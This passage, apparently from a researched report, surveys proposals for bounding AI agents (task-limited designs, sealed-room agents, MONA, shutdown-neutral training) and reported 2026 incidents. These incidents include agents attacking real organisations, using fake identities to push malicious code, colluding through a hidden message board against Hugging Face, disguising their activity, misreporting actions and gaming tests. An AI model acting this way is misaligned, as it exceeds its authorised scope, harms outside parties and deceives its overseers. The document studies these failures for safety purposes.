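- Selection. Off-task activity wastes computing power, so developers who optimise a system hard for its task will tend to remove it.

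This approach limits a system's task without limiting its knowledge. A translation system has to know a great deal about the world to translate well, but its only task is still translation.

Drexler argues that nobody needs to give a superintelligent system the whole goal of curing cancer, which many people worry it might pursue by stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Medical research already consists of separate jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments and allocating funds, and the law already requires people to oversee the dangerous ones.

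Drexler's proposal assumes that work divides cleanly into tasks, but much complex work does not, because whoever does it has to consider the whole. A service that designs an enzyme without information about how a factory will use it may choose one that fails in production. A system that does consider the whole starts to resemble the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. A group of connected services might also come to behave like an agent, and he says the conditions for preventing this need further study.

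Drexler also argues that general agents offer "no compelling value", since services can do the same work. The popularity of general-purpose chatbots suggests that many customers disagree. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after large language models had arrived, he still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. But a single language model can translate, write software and teach chemistry. Whoever deploys it then sets the limits through its instructions, its tools and the time it is given.

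Competition may loosen those bounds. Drexler expects it to push people to hand decisions to AI where speed matters, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He thinks leaders will keep control of strategic decisions, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. That is plausible as long as leaders have time to read the options.

### Yudkowsky: orders with limited effects

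Yudkowsky accepts that people may build a powerful general agent, but proposes limiting each order it receives. His *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) concerns systems that carry out short-term goals chosen by their users rather than make their own long-term plans. His example is a system that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars.

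Each order to a task-limited AI limits the result, the effort, and the region of space and time that the job may affect. The system can also consult its user before and during the work. The user only has to explain what counts as doing this job safely, which may be easier than describing everything that people value. Arbital still rates the problem as "insanely difficult", down from "impossibly difficult".

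The pass mark in the enzyme example leaves both plans tied, so the system might hijack the thousand computers anyway. A penalty for side effects would break the tie. In its simplest form, the system maximises

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures how much the plan changes everything else, and μ sets how heavily those changes count. Suppose, with invented figures, that renting one computer has an R of 1, hijacking a thousand has an R of 50, and μ is 0.01. Then even without a pass mark, renting scores 0.96 − 0.01 = 0.95 and hijacking scores 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499. This works only because u cannot rise above 1. If the company awarded a point for every enzyme, with no ceiling, a system that hijacked the computers and produced 1,000 enzymes would score 999.5.

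Researchers have not agreed on how to measure R. Every action changes something, so a useful measure has to ignore the changes people do not mind, which requires much of the information about human values that the design was supposed to do without. For example, an enzyme that cleared plastic from the sea would have an enormous effect, but one the company wants. In the discussion under the Arbital page, Yudkowsky warns that a naive penalty could lead a system to reorganise the whole universe to minimise its "impact".

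In the same discussion Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, objects that the design adds little safety and makes the system much less practical. If a person has to take part in every medium-term decision, the system soon becomes impractical, especially since that person may need advice from other AI systems that are also waiting for human decisions. Christiano would have the system predict what its user would say and ask only occasionally.

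Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what happens when a system wrongly predicts what its user would approve. Christiano expects mostly harmless failures, because a system can predict that people would refuse an order that kills them without a subtle understanding of people. Yudkowsky expects a powerful system that searches for proposals its user would approve to find an extreme one that the user approves by mistake. He would prefer a cautious system that can make a burrito and report any large effects it foresees, without predicting what people would think about AI burrito-making in the long run. Christiano's objection about cost is strong for routine work, but Yudkowsky's worry matters more as the search gets more powerful.

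Tight enough limits could also leave a system with nothing important to do. *Relevant limited AI* treats this as an open problem and describes a system that may only output mathematical proofs. A simple program checks each proof, records whether it is valid and discards it. Such a system would have few ways to harm anyone, but it is hard to see which catastrophe it could prevent. A useful system has a different problem because, as Arbital points out, an AI that obeys orders keeps tempting the people who give them for as long as they use it.

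### Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter: a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, offer the strictest limits, with a proof attached. Their agent learns by reinforcement, which means that it receives a number as a reward after each action and learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. A powerful enough agent of this kind might do best by taking control of the source of its rewards. To remove that incentive, the three researchers combine a physical room with a short horizon:

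1. The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent can only print text on a screen, and the operator enters replies and a reward between 0 and 1.
2. The agent chooses its actions to maximise the reward for the current episode and no other.
3. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. A time limit ends the episode in any case.
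4. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and the door locks again.

The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and its rewards for the episode are final by the time he leaves the room. Gaining power outside the room therefore cannot increase those rewards.

Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this reasoning. The agent has to learn what determines its reward, and its experience fits equally well with the reward being the number the operator enters or the number stored in the computer's memory. An agent that settled on the second theory might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that later altered the memory. To prevent this, they make the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that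 tracks events outside.

According to the theorem, if the memory penalty is severe enough, the agent will always plan with a harmless theory from some episode onwards, with a probability that can be made as close to 1 as desired. A theory is harmless if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on anything the agent causes outside the room. The agent also provably comes to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some early episodes and less and less often after that.

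The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The true account of the world is among the theories that the agent considers. To be safe on this point, the agent would have to consider something like every computable theory, which no real computer could do.
- Any highly accurate theory that is not harmless uses more memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared programs for ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole. The programs for larger tasks generally used larger neural networks. They did not test what matters most, whether modelling the same room together with the world outside it takes more memory than modelling the room alone.
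- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- No information leaves the room during an episode. Their design puts the operator in a glass box inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuums between the layers and explosives that destroy everything if the pressure rises. He enters text by blocking laser beams.

The theorem puts no limit on how long the agent takes to become harmless. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, but they have not proved this.

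Even if every assumption holds, the agent is only indifferent to the outside world and takes no care to protect it. The operator rewards what convinces him, so the agent has an incentive to be right only where he can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues also consider blackmail, in which an agent might threaten outside damage unless the operator rewards it. He could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This works for a threat he recognises, but it does not help if he leaves remembering a harmful design that looks useful.

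Confining the agent to a room also makes it much less useful, because it cannot search the web, run an experiment or answer a thousand customers at once. A section of Drexler's report is titled "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed", and a company would indeed find it hard to keep its best system confined while a rival connected an equally good one to the internet.

### MONA: credit for one step at a time

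*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, shortens the agent's horizon to a single step but does not confine the agent to a box. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. In multi-step hacking, an early action gets little reward itself but sets up a later one that gets a lot.

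Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it gives each action credit for the later rewards it leads to. MONA trains each action on

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for that step and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make the estimate without seeing what the step actually leads to. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose every step looks sensible to the overseer when the agent takes it.

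Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, so it could still learn to mislead the overseer.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments.

The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. Its code scored well on its own tests and badly on better, hidden tests. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones.

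In a test on loan applications, the model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one with the same finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model came close to the best score possible without using nationality.

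On a small grid, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. If one box takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to push in both takes 25, the intended route scores 0.90 and the hack scores 1.75. An agent trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, they could still find a horizon at which the agent solved the task without the hack, but it had to be longer than one step.

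The researchers designed these small tests to produce hacking. In the coding test, they told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. They also built a fourth environment, in which agents bid against each other in auctions, but ordinary training did not produce lasting collusion there, so they could not test whether MONA would have prevented it. Other language models or a computed function approved the steps in the tests instead of people, which makes the results weaker evidence about human approval.

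The benefit disappeared in a further experiment on the loan task. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulation in which a frozen copy of the model made the final decision, and used the result as the approval. The hidden nationality signals came back because the simulated outcome rewarded them.

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues cite the 37th move in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems because they think developers can still notice and correct those systems' failures. An agent trained with MONA can nevertheless outdo its overseer. In theory,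 if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

### One enzyme in 24 hours

The company now gives the enzyme task to a boxed agent. A biochemist enters the room for the agent's single 24-hour episode. She has no laboratory, telephone or reference books. The agent prints a sequence of amino acids and an argument that the protein should cut the plastic, and she questions the agent about it. Before the time runs out, she enters a reward of 0.9, and the door opens.

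No one can make the enzyme until then. If it does not work, the agent keeps its reward of 0.9, because nothing after the episode affects it. If the enzyme works but also attacks the insulation on electric cables, the agent had no reason to avoid or mention this unless the biochemist thought to ask. She can return the next day knowing more, and Cohen and colleagues suggest using a new episode to ask for the best argument that a proposal will fail. The company gets its enzyme after several rounds if the biochemist's judgement improves faster than the agent's arguments.

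With MONA, the agent can work in the laboratory. Suppose it takes 24 hourly steps. In each step, it picks a batch of variants for a robot to test and then sees the results. The robot measures how much dye each variant releases from a sample of dyed plastic. In hour 3, the agent could choose variants that loosen the dye without cutting the plastic, then spend the rest of the day improving them. Ordinary training on the final dye reading would reinforce that choice. MONA rewards it only if the approving biochemists think it is promising before they see any results, so a high reading in hour 24 cannot reinforce it.

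The agent can still cheat at the last step. If it has come across a dye-loosening variant by accident, naming that variant as its final answer is a one-step hack, and it will be rewarded for the reading. The approvers may also reject the best route, because an enzyme sometimes has to get worse before further changes can make it better, and a batch of worse enzymes looks like a mistake.

Approval also takes time. Training the agent on 10,000 practice problems would require 240,000 approvals. At a minute each, they would take one biochemist 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The company would almost certainly train a model to approve the steps instead, and the agent could then learn to exploit that model's errors.

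With MONA, too, someone else has to enforce the 24-hour limit. MONA limits how far ahead training optimizes, not how long the agent runs or what equipment it can reach. The sealed room limits all three, so an agent inside it cannot test any enzymes during the episode.

### Thornley: agents with no preference about how long they run

An agent that resists shutdown does so because it prefers running for longer, so the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents without that preference. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises the condition: the agent may prefer one course of events to another only if both last the same length of time. It might prefer collecting five coins in ten minutes to collecting three in ten minutes, but it would have no preference between any ten-minute run and any twenty-minute run, however many coins each contained.

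Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who build on Thornley's work, train agents in a grid of squares where they collect coins and can press buttons that postpone their shutdown. The reward shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agent plays ten rounds and collects every available coin. Each round earns 1 point, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier round of the same length. If the agent always chooses the long run, it earns about 6.5 points. If it cannot remember earlier rounds and chooses between long and short at random, it earns about 8.0 on average. The training therefore favours agents that choose all the available lengths equally often. The researchers also score the coins an agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a run of that length, so an agent that takes a short run is not penalised for having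 less time.

This does not set a time limit, because an agent that chooses at random will postpone its shutdown in half the rounds. That would be unacceptable in a system designing an enzyme to a deadline. The hope is that outside the grid, where postponing shutdown usually takes effort, an agent with no preference about how long it runs would not make that effort. A person still has to set the deadline and control the shutdown switch.

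Removing the preference would also leave the agent with no reason to guard against an accidental shutdown, such as a power cut halfway through the work, so its designers would have to protect it in some other way. And the condition doesn't restrict what the agent does while it is running, so it could hijack a thousand computers in the first hour and then let someone turn it off.

### Aguirre: never all three at once

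In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants developers to build only tools that lack at least one of the three.

Under that rule, a protein-design program could be far better than any biochemist because it does nothing else, and a driverless car could act alone because it only drives. A chatbot could be broad and clever if a person decided what to do with each answer. Aguirre would enforce the rule with caps on the computing power used to train and run models, and with legal liability that is heaviest for systems with all three properties.

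The proposal assumes that regulators can measure these properties and keep them apart. Autonomy looks the hardest to keep out. A programmer can connect a capable general chatbot to a laboratory robot and write a short loop that feeds each result back to it as the next question. The system can then work alone for 24 hours, although the model has not changed. A cap on computing power would not prevent this, and it would become less effective against new models as developers learned to get the same ability from less computing. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, against the wishes of companies that had already built up to it.

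*Bounded AI might be viable* considers what to do if neither a long pause nor a full solution to alignment arrives in time. It suggests looking for ways to keep the effects of AI systems bounded and interruptible even if the systems work against those bounds. Aguirre's rule would make such methods less necessary, but only if almost every capable developer obeyed it.

The case for Aguirre's rule depends partly on whether Drexler is right about incentives. If services can do everything that general agents can, companies would lose little by following the rule, and few would want to break it. If general agents are much more useful, the rule matters more and will be harder to enforce. For example, a company whose approved tool needs a biochemist at every step would have a reason to break the rule if a competitor's agent could deliver an enzyme overnight.

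## Do today's AI agents stay within the limits set for them?

The AI agents now on sale have none of the guarantees those designs aim for. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or someone's email account. Its developers have not removed its reasons to exceed a limit, so the people who run it have to impose limits from outside. Agents stayed within those limits in most test runs that developers and evaluators reported in 2026, but in a few tests they did not, and some agents attacked real organisations.

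### How people limit an agent

Operators have four main ways to limit an agent:

- Permissions. The agent can reach only the accounts, files and services that someone has connected to it. Meta lets people who use its agent, Muse, set permissions for each connected service, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*.
- Isolation. The agent works in a sandbox, a virtual computer separated from other systems. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company explains that it turns off internet access for some tasks and usually keeps agents from communicating with one another.
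- Budgets. A cap on computing, running time or money ends the run once the agent has used it up.
- Written scope. Instructions set out the systems, data and actions that the agent may use for the task, which together are its authorised scope.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some agents in OpenAI's tests in July 2026 ran for several days without a person directing them. A time limit measured in days therefore leaves room for a lot of unsupervised work.

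A sandbox or a permission can stop an agent that ignores its instructions, but a written scope works only if the agent follows it. When an agent gets somewhere it should not be, people may have set the limit wrongly, by leaving open something they meant to close or by not stating a restriction they had in mind. The agent may also have disregarded a limit that was in place, and some cases involve both problems. Better configuration can fix the first, but the second also calls for a change in the agent or a stronger barrier.

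### Limits that people set wrongly

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the data.

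The agents therefore did not break out of anything, but they responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued the attack. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model compromised one company, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

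Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of how they started, but it is less convincing for the four Opus runs, because the model had worked out that the system was real and still didn't stop. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best, but that three uncontrolled incidents are too few to establish a trend.

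Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate does not measure how reliably Claude respects a boundary, because Anthropic did not report how many of the runs had an open connection. If only a few dozen had one, the rate among those runs would be high.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity challenge so that they could download tools. It did not tell them to leave real people and organisations alone. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the challenge by seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found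 no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos runs (21%), one of the 35 Sol runs (3%) and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The 21% probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour unprompted, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and material left by an earlier one.

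AISI had also misconfigured some of the prompts, so agents wrongly believed they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests it expected people to object. But AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and an agent that believed it was in a simulation might also hide what it had done.

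### Limits that agents disregarded

In OpenAI's July tests, agents worked on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI had isolated the agents from the internet and from one another, and had instructed them to use only the specified flaw.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

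Many of these agents knew that they were exceeding their authorised scope. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but weighed this against the goal of solving its task. METR concludes that agents joined the attack because they thought the results would help the group and because they tended to help their "peers". Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others.

If there were at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the message board. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it. Isolation seems to have mattered a great deal, since few agents resisted once they were in contact with others already cheating.

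Impossible tasks also played a large part. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the incident. The agents could already work out the hidden answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

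The message board also weakened the limits on time. Budgets limited how long each agent ran, but the project could continue after any one agent stopped. An agent with an apparently impossible task passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more budget left. Other agents, with little budget left, ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts but would inform the group.

People also made mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. By the time of the July attack, the company had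 evidence that its isolation was failing, so the attack was partly a case of people setting a limit wrongly.

METR's counts are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. METR had most of the messages and transcripts but relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered.

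A smaller case followed in October. Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave agents the deliberately impossible task of obtaining the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the benchmark, and in three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a test address that Epoch had set up. The researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents returned to the real one, and agents kept looking for other routes after direct access was blocked. These details come from andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of a BleepingComputer report.

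The researchers' instructions encouraged the agents to persist, so they share the blame for the first attempts. After the move and the block, the agents were disregarding limits. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

### What the developers changed

After July, OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and began requiring automated monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. It is also training agents to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks and restarted its largest run on 28 August.

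On 20 September an agent that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Detection had clearly improved since July, when the alert that led investigators to the main attack on Hugging Face came eight days after the attack began. The response was slow, though, and if the alert counted as one of the most severe, staff took about five times as long as the new rule allowed.

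| Case | Limit | How often agents crossed it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, April to July | No internet access, stated but not in force | 6 of 141,006 runs | A halt to cyber tests; plans for more monitoring and closer checks on outside firms |
| AISI's test, July | Internet open, with no written limit on its use | 10 of 122 runs | Narrower internet access, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |
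| OpenAI's tests, July | No internet, agents kept apart, one permitted method | About 1,200 of tens of thousands of agents | Stronger isolation, compulsory monitoring, a partial training pause |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | No internet | One agent reported | A pause in training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |

AISI now holds that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Anthropic has more confidence in instructions and thinks a prompt listing the systems in scope would probably have prevented its incidents. That may be true of agents that misunderstood their situation, but such a prompt would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents had clear instructions and discussed them at length.

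### Testing for scope before release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model carried on without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or misreported what it had done. The press accounts give no figures for how often this happened.

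The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain said it was hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI plans to investigate why the model got worse at staying in scope.

Results for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, varied with the test. OpenAI, whose evaluations included a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, according to Mint. Both results could be right, since a model can improve on everyday work and get worse on the tasks where a lapse does most damage. Transformer, a publication about AI, says GPT-6 Astra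 is remarkably aware of being evaluated, so it may behave better in tests than elsewhere.

### What the tests cannot show about ordinary use

AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Its agents, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, were working on hacking tasks without the safeguards in customers' versions. OpenAI found that the instructions and software ChatGPT uses could make its model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, but its summary omits the starting rate. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, for example, a million such tasks would still produce about 100 compromises. Most customers do not ask for anything like an ExploitGym task, so the number in ordinary use could be far lower.

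Tests may also make agents look worse or better than they would be in an office. An agent may behave worse if it mistakes a real system for a simulation, and better if it notices that it is being tested.

Evidence from ordinary use is thinner, and some of it comes from companies that sell protection against these problems. One of them, NordLayer, described a coding assistant that needed a single access token. The file with the token also held production passwords, and the assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service in 10 sessions over three weeks, according to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*. Whoever gave the assistant that file had set its permissions too broadly.

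NewCore, another security company, reported that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to get into apps on its employees' accounts. One bot's owner told it four times not to act on its own, but the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to, according to Daily Caller News Foundation. Technical limits kept the bots from reaching any employee data, even though the written instructions had been ignored. Meta's Muse, however, read an employee's private Signal messages. The employee did not recall granting access, and Meta called such cases isolated.

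On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training its models to resist hidden instructions, but is not certain, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

The published cases are probably a small part of the record. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Nobody can work out how often agents exceed their limits in ordinary use without knowing how many tasks those episodes came from.

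## Where does the comparison between limited weapons and limited AI hold, and where does it fail?

People have placed limits on unsupervised weapons for more than a century and on AI agents for only a few years. Several writers have linked the two fields.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, extend it to AI generally, using driverless cars and hiring software as examples. Their first requirement is that people define the domain in which a system ought to operate and that the system stay inside it. They borrow this idea from car makers, who specify the roads and weather in which an automated car may drive itself. They then add moral limits to the technical ones. For example, a hammer can injure someone, but people ought to use it for nails.

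Richard, Frase and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). They ask whether testers can vouch for an AI agent within a "bounded mission envelope", meaning one specified role in one specified context. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that current evidence cannot support broad claims about such agents but might support narrow ones. They inferred this from the literature and ran no experiments.

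Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, defines autonomy in the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020) as the freedom to perform some tasks in some environment for some period of time. That definition covers a thermostat, a Harpy and a coding agent, and it includes three of the operating limits.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Rebecca Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) compared agents that escape a sandbox with armed agents that escape the constraints armies place on them. Her example, the Zaporizhzhia strike, fits badly because the reports describe a drone that missed while attacking where its operators had sent it, not one that escaped their constraints.

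These writers compare the two fields broadly. The limit-by-limit pairing in the table is an inference from how each limit works.

| Limit on a weapon | Nearest limit on an AI agent | What enforces the weapon's limit | What enforces the agent's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | Running time; in training, episode length | A timer, and in the end an empty tank | A program that ends the run |
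| Search area | Permitted environment | A software boundary, a fence or a mooring | Sandbox and account permissions |
| Target class | Task description | A sensor and its target profile | Mostly the agent's own reading of its instructions |
| Cap on engagements | Action budget | The number of warheads, or a counter | A counter outside the agent |
| Self-destruction or self-deactivation | Expiry or shutdown | An explosive charge or a flat battery | Expired passwords, or a person who ends the run |

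### Time and place

A limit on flight time is closer to a cap on an AI system's running time than to a limit on episode length. The two-hour limit in the radar box ends the munition's flight. An episode limits which rewards count in training, so it shapes what the system tries to achieve, but the system may keep running afterwards. A munition with nine hours of fuel and a two-hour order gains nothing from flying the other seven hours, whereas an agent rewarded for later results may gain a lot from running past its cap.

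Permission goes out of date for an AI agent, as it does for a weapon. Suppose a manager gives an agent a list of duplicate orders on Monday and tells it to cancel them when the suppliers' offices open. By Wednesday a warehouse may be relying on one of the duplicates. If a change like that happens once every two days on average, the chance that the list is still right is 78% after 12 hours and 37% after two days. Like a careful commander, the manager can put an expiry time on the instruction, after which the agent has to ask again.

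A time limit restricts software less tightly than it restricts a drone. The tank-hunting munition can search at most 300 square kilometres in two hours because it can only fly so fast. An agent's operator can run a hundred copies at once, which turns two hours into 200 hours of work. To limit how much the software does, the operator has to cap the copies' combined running time.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent's "action space" as whatever it can reach, including its tools, permissions and the systems it can communicate with. The action space corresponds to a weapon's search area, and the advice about choosing an empty place carries over well. A company that gives an agent a copy of its database with invented customers has removed most of what the agent could harm, even if it performs badly.

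However, a small breach can extend an AI agent's reach far more than a weapon's. If a drone strays up to a kilometre past every side of a 20-by-20-kilometre box, it adds about 83 square kilometres, or a fifth more ground. If an agent is allowed to use ten systems, and each system holds passwords to five others, using those passwords could open 50 more systems. Using the passwords found there could open another 250.

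An agent's boundary can also change when an ally joins, without anyone deciding to change it, unlike the limits a commander sets on a weapon. Richard and colleagues describe a coalition whose members connect their command systems to a shared layer of agents. When another country joins, the list of systems that testers approved and the record of what each country is responsible for are immediately out of date.

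Richard and colleagues also doubt that testers can simply copy the car makers. Weather, road types and speeds are fairly easy to specify in advance, but military commanders face opponents who change the conditions on purpose. An AI agent that files expense claims probably works in conditions closer to a car's.

### Targets and tasks

A task description only roughly captures what a user wants, just as a target profile only roughly captures a target class. A munition's profile can also match tractors and excavators. An AI agent told to reduce a company's computing bill could use any method the user forgot to rule out, such as deleting the backups. Testers can show a munition's seeker 150 objects that resemble its targets, but it is hard to define a representative sample of unacceptable ways to cut a computing bill.

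Richard and colleagues give a military example in which an agent proposes two changes to a battle plan. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other reassigns the unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before that attack begins, and would leave the attacking force exposed. Because both changes reassign a unit, a tester who groups actions by type might check only one of them. Like the bus with and without soldiers on board, the two actions look the same but their circumstances differ.

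The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to target only military objectives by nature. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a list of actions that are always acceptable, such as reading a public web page or saving a file in its own folder. This list would be useful, but it would exclude most of what people want agents to do.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope" for the remaining actions. Institutions often approve a rule instead of each decision, and an agent could work the same way. In symbols, the envelope is

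D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

where A is everything the agent could do. The four conditions are roughly that an action fits the meaning of the request, that there is enough evidence for it, that it follows the required procedure and that the institution permits it. Inside the envelope the agent acts. At the edge it has to ask, and outside it must refer the matter to someone or do nothing.

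Often nobody can be certain that an action meets all four conditions, so the proposal requires more confidence for more serious actions. If an agent is 99% sure of each condition and the uncertainties are independent, it is about 96% sure of all four. That would be enough to book a meeting room if the rule required 90% confidence, but not to make a payment if the rule required 99%.

This is better than anything available to a jammed munition, which cannot contact an operator. But if the agent or a similar model supplies the percentages, the limit depends on the judgement it is supposed to restrain.

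### Counting and stopping

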